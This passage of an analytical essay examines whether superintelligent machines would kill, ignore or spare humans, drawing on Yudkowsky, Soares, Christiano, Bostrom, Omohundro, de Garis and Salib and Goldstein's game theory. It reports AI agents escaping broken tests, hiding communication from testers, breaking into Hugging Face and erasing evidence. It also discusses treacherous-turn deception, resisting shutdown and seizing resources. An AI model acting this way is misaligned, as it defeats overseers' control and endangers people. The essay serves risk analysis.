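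Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that an empty Galaxy was never unlikely. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as how often life begins, although some of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The result can be very misleading. If there is a 1 percent chance of 10,000 civilisations and a 99 percent chance of none, the average is 100, but the Galaxy is probably empty. After accounting for the uncertainty, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find it quite plausible that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. If so, we don't need a theory of machine psychology to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

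An explanation based on withdrawal needs such a theory, and the theory has to apply to almost every civilisation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković admit that a single unusual civilisation, or one group within it, would invalidate an explanation that depends on all of them behaving alike, but suggest that large civilisations could enforce the same behaviour on everyone in their territory. This might work, but the enforcing civilisation would then be controlling a whole region of space rather than withdrawing.

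The apparently empty sky is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ivliev points out that a search for galaxies with unusual waste heat found no obvious cases of galaxies dominated by advanced civilisations, but such a search would not detect small probes. In the "grabby aliens" model, which Ivliev also discusses, expanding civilisations take over the places where later ones could have arisen. Young civilisations like ours can then exist only where the expansion has not yet arrived, so they may see an empty sky even if expansion is common elsewhere.

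People still use transcension to explain why we have found no sign of alien intelligence. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint, argues that advanced intelligences have transcended in a way that leaves us unable to detect them. Finding nothing for longer would not support this over the view that nobody is there. Even if we learned that machines elsewhere had withdrawn, we wouldn't know what had happened to their makers, because the machines could have killed them before withdrawing.

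On balance, our failure to detect alien civilizations gives little support to the idea that our own machines would lose interest in us. The rarity of such civilizations would explain it at least as well, with fewer assumptions.

### Building another machine

Another problem with the withdrawal scenario is that a machine that stops responding is useless to the people who paid for it. They would probably treat it as a failure, change its training and build another. If that one withdrew too, they could try again until they had a machine that kept acting in the world. What happens to humans would then depend on that machine.

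Even if each machine is very likely to withdraw, it is unlikely that all of them will if developers keep building more. If every new machine had an independent 90 percent chance of withdrawing, the chance of twenty in a row doing so would be only 12 percent. The real chance might be lower, since developers would learn from each failure and select against the trait. Developers might become frightened and stop, but withdrawal would then be universal only if everyone else able to build such a machine stopped too.

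These attempts would not be independent if high intelligence itself caused withdrawal, as Lem's levels and Smart's hypothesis both suggest, because every machine that became intelligent enough would withdraw. But developers could respond by keeping their machines just below that level. Golem holds itself at such a level while it gives its lectures, and it is already far more intelligent than any human. A machine like that would not have lost interest in humans and could still take over.

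The first machine could prevent all this by stopping humans from building a second, much as the guards do in the aestivation hypothesis. It would then have to keep watching people, and it might have a reason to use force against them.

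## Would humans survive if the machines were indifferent to them?

A machine that is indifferent to humans could stay on Earth and keep building things all over the solar system, with no preference about whether people live or die. Many people find this reassuring because they think the universe holds so much energy and matter that no machine would bother with the Earth's small share.

### A gap in the Dyson swarm

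Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, answered this reasoning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 reply to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. He supposes that the machines are building a Dyson swarm and that people ask them to leave a gap so that the Earth still gets its light. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so leaving the gap would reduce the machines' energy supply by that fraction.

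The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly what the French businessman Bernard Arnault was worth, is $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, though he could easily afford to. Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault pays for something depends mostly on whether he wants to. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would almost certainly spend nothing on any particular one.

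A machine with no interest in people is in the same position. It gets slightly less energy if it leaves the gap, and nothing it values makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky also denies that people could buy the light through trade, because they would have to use it to produce more for the machines than the machines could produce with it themselves.

Arnault is an awkward example because he does give money away. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. But he chose the causes, so the donations fit Yudkowsky's claim that what matters is wanting to pay. They also show that a machine would need to care about people only a little to spare them, which is a different argument from saying that the universe is large. Another reader objected that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which seems easier to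 grant than a gift. That would help if the machine respected property, but a completely indifferent machine would do so only if it had something to gain.

Yudkowsky also calculates how little energy people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need

8 × 10⁹ × 100 W = 8 × 10¹¹ W

or 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach the Earth. The 800 gigawatts is about one part in 200,000 of the Earth's sunlight. As a share of Arnault's fortune, it would be less than a twentieth of a cent.

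Crops usually turn less than 1 percent of the light that falls on them into food, so growing enough for everyone takes at least 80 trillion watts of sunlight, or about one part in 2,000 of what the Earth receives. A machine could therefore keep people alive on a small fraction of this planet's sunlight if that were one of its goals.

### Taking the Earth as well

Yudkowsky also wrote the much-repeated line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023) uses it in *But why would the AI kill us?* to answer people who expect the machines to mine asteroids and ignore the Earth.

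Human bodies would be a poor source of raw material, since everyone alive weighs about 400 million tonnes altogether, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The line makes more sense if it includes the rock, water and air that people depend on. Amadori and colleagues cite *The Compendium*, a document by Connor Leahy and others, which warns that machines that need computing power could level cities to make room for data centres and use the rubble as building material.

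Living things could also be burned for energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This is about right for land. All the living things on Earth contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. But the Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so a machine with access to the Sun would seem to have little reason to burn them.

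Soares replies that the machine can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting if it would yield more energy than it takes to collect. Extra energy early on could also let the machine design and launch its spacecraft sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, so a machine whose goal was to acquire as many as possible would permanently lose some with every delay.

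*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered although few people wish them harm and many try to protect them. People want land and timber, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land of their own.

This argument is stronger over decades than over weeks. A machine with only a few factories would have to choose where to put them, and each one it built on Earth would be one it could not build in the asteroid belt. Once it had used the best sites, it would have a reason to turn to worse ones. Machines that could copy themselves might reach that point quickly.

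The machines might also start in our own solar system. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They had humans in mind, but the engineering would be the same for machines. The launch would use about six hours of the Sun's output, so the civilisation would first need a Dyson swarm to collect that energy. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed building the swarm out of Mercury.

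Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy and that a tenth of this goes into throwing material into space. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years. The new collectors then beam energy back to the planet, which speeds up the digging. By their estimate, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of it would disappear in the last four. Half of its mass would be enough for a shell of mirrors half a millimetre thick around the whole Sun. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same plan, Armstrong calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption, while the daring one would be that materials become so good that this is unnecessary.

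The 31 years are only a rough guide, because nobody has ever taken apart even an asteroid. The Earth would be much harder to take apart than Mercury at the start of the project, but the energy needed would be much less of an obstacle once the swarm was finished. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. The Earth would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or a little over a week of the Sun's output. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, this becomes seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to process the material.

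A swarm at Mercury's distance also makes the $77 gap harder to build. The Sun is a wide disc, so the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for the whole disc to be visible from the Earth. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would pass through it, and most of that light would miss the Earth. On Arnault's scale that costs $2.3 million, unless the machines put more collectors further out to catch the light that would miss the planet. This is still a tiny fraction of the machines' income, but a machine that cared very little about people might pay $77 and not $2.3 million.

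### How people would die

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that a malicious machine was a less probable danger than one that didn't care about people and would wipe them out while trying to do something else.

One danger is the loss of sunlight. Soares expects the Earth to freeze if machines enclose the Sun, but this depends on what they do with their waste heat. Machines that run on sunlight turn nearly all of it into heat, which they have to radiate away. If a swarm at Mercury's distance radiated evenly outwards, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does today, but as infrared. Plants can't use infrared at those wavelengths, so crops would fail in permanent darkness even if the seas stayed liquid.

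If the machines sent their heat in other directions, the Earth would be warmed only by its interior, which gives off less than a tenth of a watt per square metre. That would keep the surface at about 35 K (nearly −240 °C), cold enough to freeze the air. In either case, survivors would have to grow food under lamps. Feeding today's population this way would take several times as much power as humanity now uses.

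The Earth might become uninhabitable long before that. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, commented on Soares's post that the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. Machines would presumably build their first industries on Earth, because people will have built the machines here.

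Heat is one such by-product. People currently use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If machines used a hundred times as much, from fusion reactors, for example, their waste heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. At a thousand times today's use, the extra heat would be about 40 watts per square metre. This is close to the point where a humid atmosphere can't radiate heat away fast enough and the seas start to evaporate without limit. An industry that doubled in size every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

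Even then, boiling away the oceans would take thousands of years, but the heat would kill people long before that. Machines would have some reason to avoid this, since electronics also work badly in the heat, and they could do so by moving their hottest industries into space. They would have less reason to keep the air breathable, and might remove the oxygen because it corrodes metal equipment.

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the machines by about a month, and that killing people would gain them between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A completely indifferent machine would not give up even that much. Christiano thinks a conflict between powerful AI systems is a more likely cause of human extinction than complete indifference. A month makes almost no difference to what machines as a whole can eventually collect, but if several of them are fighting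 over the solar system, a lead of a few days could give one of them a much larger share. Even a machine with some concern for people might then destroy their habitat to avoid falling behind.

### Would some machine always want more?

All of this assumes that at least one machine would seek vast amounts of energy and materials. If every superintelligence sought only a few gigawatts, none would build a Dyson swarm or cover the Earth with factories. Yudkowsky recognises that his argument depends on this assumption and gives several reasons for accepting it.

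His simplest defence is that commercial pressure would work against machines that don't try very hard. Developers would replace an AI that took a small solar panel, escaped into the woods and bothered nobody, just as they would replace one that withdrew. AI companies say they want to cure cancer and ageing, which an easygoing AI probably couldn't do, and a rival company could always make a little more money with a more determined one.

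Yudkowsky thought this determination was already visible in 2024, in OpenAI's model o1. In a security exercise, o1 had to break into a piece of software and find a hidden code, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found another way in through a second fault, started a new copy of the software and had it print the code. Yudkowsky argued that OpenAI had rewarded o1 for solving difficult problems, which taught it to notice errors, back up and look for another route, even though nobody had trained it to escape from broken tests.

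In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went much further in a similar exercise. According to CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, one of them set up a message board to communicate with others without the testers' knowledge. Together they got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find information that would help them beat their tests. Some then tried to erase the evidence. OpenAI later disclosed at least 13 similar incidents.

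These incidents are much stronger evidence than the o1 case that AI agents will pursue a goal in ways that harm outsiders. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it had something useful to them, and they didn't need to be hostile to it to do so. By-product extinction is supposed to work the same way on a larger scale.

But the incidents don't show that the agents wanted ever more of anything. An agent that wanted only to pass its test would have a reason to break in, and so would an agent that wanted to pass as many tests as possible forever. The break-in is therefore almost no evidence of which kind these agents were. To find out, we would need to see what such agents do once they have passed and can still take more.

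Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people. Someone who seems to have no ambition has usually never had the chance to run the world, so we can't be sure he would turn it down. This is a fair warning against taking comfort from modest behaviour, but we also can't conclude that agents that have never had the chance would take it.

### Machines that settle for enough

Developers could try to build machines whose goals can be completed. A maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose each paperclip is worth one unit and the threshold is nine. A 90 percent chance of ten paperclips is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the satisficer can accept that option.

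Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might not remain one. If U is utility and E means "expected value of", then in general

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximiser makes the best available choice every time and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer with a long and complicated plan might therefore find it easier to turn itself into a maximiser and let that carry out the plan.

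A reader called BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows she would take the nine, since that is enough for her, so her expected total is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and her expected total would be (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her threshold, so she has a reason to become one.

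The example depends on Sally falling short of her threshold if she stays as she is. If a satisficer already has a plan that reaches its threshold, the inequality only shows that becoming a maximiser would also be good enough. Armstrong's definition doesn't determine which option it would choose. A weak machine might even avoid becoming a maximiser, because an attempt to seize the world could provoke opposition and fail, but a machine that nobody could resist would not have this reason to hold back.

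Developers could instead cap the value itself, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing. A capped machine would reject some gambles that Armstrong's satisficer might accept, such as a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. It might still never finish, because it can always become a little more certain that it has nine paperclips. The page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website describes a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could use any spare energy to recheck the colour and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue.

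A small penalty for each joule the machine uses would stop this, because the machine would stop checking the car once the extra certainty was worth less than the energy needed to get it. But the penalty would also have to cover everything the machine builds. Yudkowsky points out that if it covers only the machine's own effort, the solution that takes the least effort may be to build a successor without the penalty. Armstrong thinks it would be very tricky to write a rule that stopped a machine from releasing a maximiser.

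A machine might have its own reasons not to build a successor, though. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the common assumption that AIs would want to make themselves more capable. Like its human makers, a machine that built something cleverer than itself would have to be sure that the new machine shared its goals. It might still build a successor if it had solved this problem or was careless about it.

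The hardest case to rule out is a machine with a mixture of limited and unlimited goals. You don't hoard oxygen once you have enough to breathe, but your desire to improve the world may have no limit. If it has none, your desires as a whole are unlimited. Yudkowsky expects training to produce minds with perhaps a hundred different preferences that nobody chose, and only one of them has to be unlimited for the machine to want the whole Sun.

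The likelihood of that depends on how common insatiable preferences are. If each of a hundred preferences had an independent 5 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be under 10 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Having many preferences also makes it more likely that at least one favours keeping humans alive.

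Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if an AI largely wants to help but also has preferences that are easy to satisfy, developers could satisfy them so that it has less reason to cheat. It also warns that this won't work indefinitely, because there is still a high risk that AIs with unintended but easily satisfied preferences will take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

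Even a machine with limited wants might need a lot to satisfy them. A machine that wanted only the output of a single power station could leave almost everything else alone, but one that needed a whole solar system would start with ours. If it were indifferent to people, it would have no reason to leave out the Earth.

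## Why would machines kill humans to prevent reprisal?

A machine that is indifferent to people might still kill them on purpose if they were a danger to it. They could be a danger in three ways, which writers often treat as a single worry that humans will fight back. People might switch the machine off, or change its goals, before it has secured control. They might retaliate after a takeover or a war. They might build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. Switching a machine off requires access to its hardware, retaliating requires weapons, and building a rival requires chips and know-how, so a machine could remove one of these dangers and still face the others.

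"Fear" is shorthand for the motive, though the machine needn't feel anything. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems can learn complex strategies whether or not they have subjective experience.

### The off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with harmless goals could still be harmful. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection. Another leads almost all systems to protect their utility function, the formal statement of what they value, from modification, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change theirs. A machine with both drives would resist being retrained or switched off. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis refined the same idea four years later.

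These drives explain why a machine would want to stay on. To conclude that it would kill people, we need a longer argument:

1. The machine can achieve its goal only if it keeps running with that goal unchanged.
2. People can switch it off or retrain it.
3. They probably will, once they find out what its goal is.
4. The machine is able to kill them.
5. Killing them is the best way to make sure that it stays on.

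The fifth premise is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues list other ways for a superintelligence to avoid shutdown. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or hack into critical systems and use them to bargain.

The machine could also wait before attacking. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines developers whose experience has taught them that smarter AIs are safer. They test a new one in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm, and release it because it behaves well. But an AI with bad goals would also behave well in the sandbox, and would get better at it as it grew smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". According to *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine does best by trading with people and seeming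 friendly until it can take what it wants by force and resist anyone who tries to shut it down.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) predicted that critics would attack the reasoning in this part of Bostrom's book. One difficulty, which also affected Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, is that good behaviour becomes weak evidence of good goals. But a treacherous machine has to know when it is safe to misbehave, and Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. This is part of the ability that Bostrom's story requires, but it doesn't show whether any of these systems would want to seize control.

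A machine that waits until nobody can stop it no longer has to fear being shut down, which weakens the argument that it would kill people to prevent reprisal. In Bostrom's account, it then starts to reshape the world to suit its goals, and any resulting deaths would be a by-product. Fear of shutdown therefore gives the machine a good reason to hide its goals but a much weaker reason to kill everybody. Fear of shutdown would matter most to a machine that had to act early, perhaps because its developers were about to replace it.

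### Retaliation

A machine that has taken over may still face billions of angry people. Some of them might try to regain control or take revenge, and they might still have weapons that could seriously damage the machine. If killing them were easier than either disarming them or defending itself, the machine would have a reason to kill them.

Christiano, in his comment on Soares's post, accepts a version of this argument for weak AI. Such an AI might kill most humans because that is the easiest way to win a conflict, because it is carrying out threats it made to get them to back down, or because it has no other way to be sure they are harmless. For a very powerful AI, he thinks the danger from humans is a "rounding error". He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than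 a trillionth of its resources.

Fear of reprisal gives machines a reason to kill people only while people can still retaliate. A machine gains nothing by punishing people who have already lost their weapons, unless punishment is one of its goals. Nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and disabling those sounds much easier than killing eight billion people, though it might still be hard. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute about whether AI could find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the possible countermeasures. If he is right, machines might have to worry about retaliation for longer.

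Before a takeover, the same weapons might deter a machine from attempting one. But Rendall and colleagues argue that the only chance to stop a machine would come before it became superintelligent. People would then have a reason to act early, and a machine that expected this would have a reason to act even earlier. Both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate, a problem that some writers model as a prisoner's dilemma.

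### A rival superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds a reason that would apply even if people had no weapons. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them, and the second might have a chance against the first even if humans alone did not. The first machine could monitor everyone closely enough to catch any attempt, despite clever people's best efforts to evade it, but Soares thinks killing them would be much easier.

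Even if people promised never to switch the machine off, they could still build a rival to it. It would not help much if most people were friendly to the machine, because a small group could build the rival, and might do so by accident while trying to build something useful.

Soares compares killing people with watching them, but the machine could also take away their equipment. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so seizing a fairly small number of factories would set back any new project. This might not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, so the machine would then have to confiscate ordinary computers too. People would survive, but with little technology and no power. In the discussion under his post, Soares gives a low probability to a future in which humans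 stay in the solar system, permanently stuck at a low level of technology.

### Guards, allies and the size of the lead

A commenter on Soares's post argued that a machine civilisation could easily guard people. Several superintelligent police for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body, and far less than a trillionth of the civilisation's resources. The police could also look after the place where the humans lived. They would just be extra copies of the robots and software the machines used everywhere else.

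The cost is easy to estimate. If each person had ten guards and each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, guarding 8 billion people would take

8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 100 W = 8 × 10¹² W

This is about 40 percent of the power that humanity now uses, but only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm would hardly notice it. A machine running on a single one-gigawatt data centre would need 8,000 times its power supply to provide that much.

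A simple model shows how a machine might weigh its options. Let V be the value of everything that it hopes to gain. If it leaves people alive, it pays g to guard them and runs a risk q that they defeat it anyway. If it tries to kill them all, it pays k for the attack, loses help from them worth h, and runs a risk r that the attack fails and it loses everything. Fear of reprisal is a sufficient reason to kill only if

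g + qV > k + h + rV

Suppose people would have a 5 percent chance of defeating the machine if it left them alive, and an attack on them would have a 1 percent chance of failing. Leaving aside the other drawbacks of killing them, the machine saves 4 percent of V by doing so. By Christiano's estimates, this saving is about a billionth of V or less for a very powerful machine. The motive is therefore strongest when machines are barely ahead of people, and it weakens as their lead grows.

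The motive to kill humans doesn't disappear completely, because a machine with no concern for people and no use for them might kill them even to save a billionth of V. But almost any reason to keep them alive would outweigh such a small gain.

Weak machines have a much stronger reason to keep people alive, because they need people to run the power stations and make the chips. People could also be useful allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. That would be risky for the AI, since a government could use the code and instructions to help build a rival. But the possibility of such an alliance gives a machine in the middle of a takeover a reason to protect at least some people.

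The most dangerous period may therefore come a little later, when robots can do the essential work and an attack would probably succeed, but the machines don't yet have the resources to guard everyone. The more slowly they pass through this period, the longer killing people will look worthwhile to them. A single attack could not be undone, even if the machines later became strong enough to guard people instead.

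The machine should also have less to fear from a rival over time. If the first machine's industry doubles every year, a rival that starts ten years later and grows at the same rate will always be about a thousand times smaller. Some analysts think that AI will favour attackers over defenders, so a small rival might still do a lot of damage. But Soares suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep any conflict over resources short. If so, the machine would soon be far ahead of anything people could build, and his argument about rivals would be strong only briefly.

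### The artilect war

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted that humans would strike first, against other humans. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of a book published in 2005, describes a conflict over "artilects", or artificial intellects, with godlike intelligence. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) discusses the moral dilemmas such machines raise.

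The Cosmists want to build artilects. They see this as humanity's destiny and a kind of scientific religion, and they value a single artilect above trillions of people. Their opponents, the Terrans, think artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. De Garis expects engineers to build artilects by artificial evolution, which would make them too complex to predict, so the Cosmists could never show that artilects were safe. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Terrans hate them as much as they hate the Cosmists, because a grain of added material could compute trillions of times more than the rest of the brain.

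In de Garis's scenario, the quarrel begins when household robots, which get cleverer every year, or other machines cause a disaster. A robot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might get out of control, or machines might wreck the stock market. Governments eventually ban any machine above a safe level of intelligence, and the Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them set up a colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they work on artilects and on small but terrible weapons, such as artificial plagues that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, they threaten to vaporise the colony, and war follows.

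In the shorter version de Garis published in 2008, the Terrans know they have to act before artilects and Cyborgs become too powerful to defeat. They seize the world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have expected this and are ready to fight back.

De Garis predicts that billions of people will die, which he calls "gigadeath". His main evidence is the rising death toll of major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If we draw an exponential curve from the first of these wars to the last and extend it to 2090, we get about 5 to 20 billion deaths, and the upper figure is more than the current world population. This is weak evidence, because the Taiping Rebellion in China killed some 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century, which doesn't fit the curve, and no war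 since 1945 has killed anywhere near as many people as the Second World War.

De Garis also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 percent did. People who attend a lecture on artilects may not be typical, though, and voting to build artilects is very different from being willing to kill for them. De Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger felt real. He described himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist.

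In this war, humans kill humans, and the artilects don't have to attack anyone. In the 2008 version, the Terrans strike because they want to win before artilects exist. Even a perfectly friendly artilect would not prevent the war if the Terrans couldn't be sure it was friendly. The war needn't cause extinction. If the Terrans win, the survivors suppress the research even more harshly, until a new generation of Cosmists tries again. De Garis thinks this cycle could repeat several times before the Cosmists finally win. Only then would humanity's fate depend on whether the artilects exterminated people or ignored them.

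The two dangers could still make each other worse. If an artilect already existed when the Terrans began their purge, it would have good reason to expect an attack. Sending it away would not calm the Terrans, because they would worry that it might come back.

De Garis's story also depends on slow progress. He expects decades in which machines are clever enough to frighten people but not clever enough to escape human control. He admits he may be wrong and that artilects might outpace people in seconds, which he says would make the debate about whether to build them irrelevant.

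### Four scenarios with one outcome

In *Will computers revolt?*, a 2019 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the software developer Charles Simon considers four ways machines might overtake humans and expects all of them to have much the same outcome. In the first, people live peacefully with the machines and gradually hand over control by taking their advice. In the second, a "mad man" uses the first powerful systems to seize wealth or political power. In the third, a "mad machine" turns on people, and in the fourth, people rise up against the machines.

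The outcome they share is machine dominance, but Simon doesn't expect extermination. He expects humans to survive without power. In his scenario, machines become the leading intelligence on Earth and build their own civilisation, while a smaller human population lives comfortably and has little to do with them. He compares people's position to that of pets.

Simon doubts that machines would have much reason to fear people. An AI with good backups can survive the destruction of its hardware, so its owners would keep copies of its data in bomb-proof vaults and reload it after an attack. He thinks a machine would try to preserve itself only if someone programmed it to, and that developers would have no use for one that resisted replacement. Even in a human uprising, he expects most of the fighting to be between people, with governments defending the computers much as the British authorities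 defended mechanical looms against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed them in the early nineteenth century.

Backups would help protect a machine from retaliation, but not from people who controlled all the copies or could change its goals. Simon himself says that AIs would deal with a dangerous machine by tracking down and destroying every backup. His claim about self-preservation also conflicts with that of Omohundro, who expects the drive to appear unless someone deliberately prevents it. Developers could discard machines that openly resisted replacement, but they would miss any that pretended to cooperate, such as the one Bostrom describes.

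Simon takes more seriously the possibility that machines might come to see people as a serious risk. He notes that humans hunted wolves because they threatened cattle, and are proud of having wiped out smallpox in the wild. He advises humanity to solve problems such as war and pollution before machines impose their own solutions. Even in the comfortable future he describes, the machines won't tolerate destructive or dangerous humans, and will "remove" the few who can't be constructive. He doesn't say what removal involves. The rest survive because the machines can tell who is dangerous, which would require watching everyone.

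## Would both sides do better to trade than to strike first?

A machine might attack people only because it expected them to attack it, and people might attack the machine for the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), published when the United States and the Soviet Union each worried about a surprise nuclear attack by the other. He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

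Suppose that peace is worth 10 to each side and striking an unprepared enemy is worth 8. If both strike, each gets 2, and a side that waits while the other strikes gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side will strike, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 2p, so striking is better when p is above 50 percent. If better weapons raise the value of striking an unprepared enemy to 9.5, striking is better when p is above 20 percent. Peace is still the best result for both sides, but waiting now makes sense only for a side that is at least 80 percent sure the other won't strike, up from 50 percent.

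One way to reduce the incentive to strike first in the Cold War was to build weapons that could survive a surprise attack. A machine with backups that people couldn't delete would similarly have less reason to strike early. But developers would be reluctant to allow such backups because they could no longer switch the machine off.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think that humans and advanced AIs would start out in a worse position than this, because each side would do better to attack even if the other were certain to stay peaceful. Salib is the legal scholar who doubts that AIs will want to improve themselves, and Goldstein is a philosopher. They consider AIs that are somewhat misaligned, able to reason strategically and moderately powerful, meaning that an AI might defeat humanity but couldn't count on it.

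Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If an AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would take the company's side, so the AI faces a threat from far more people than its owners. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone shares the risk that it will fight back.

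In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side can either ignore the other and pursue its own goals or attack. For humans, shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. An attacker tries to disempower the other side permanently, since anything less would leave an enemy able to regroup. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
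| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, because the AI does better by attacking in both cases. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it. A side that became certain of the other's good intentions would still attack, because it would get 2,000 more by attacking than by ignoring the other side, compared with 1,000 more if it expected an attack.

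Only the order of the payoffs matters. The dilemma disappears if a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth less than 3,000, perhaps because the attacker would destroy something it depended on. The best reply to peace is then peace, and the two sides have only Schelling's problem to overcome. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations could be in that position. If war between two attackers were worse than defeat, the game would become chicken, in which each side tries to make the other back down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that either game could be a better model. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

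### A right not to be harmed

Salib and Goldstein think the threat of punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A promise of better treatment might seem more useful. Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals, but still let its owner make it work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein model this by raising the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when it obeys and humans exploit it, and lowering the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. With these payoffs, neither side attacks, because the AI prefers obeying (1,500) to war (1,000) and humans prefer exploiting the AI (3,500) to ignoring it (3,000).

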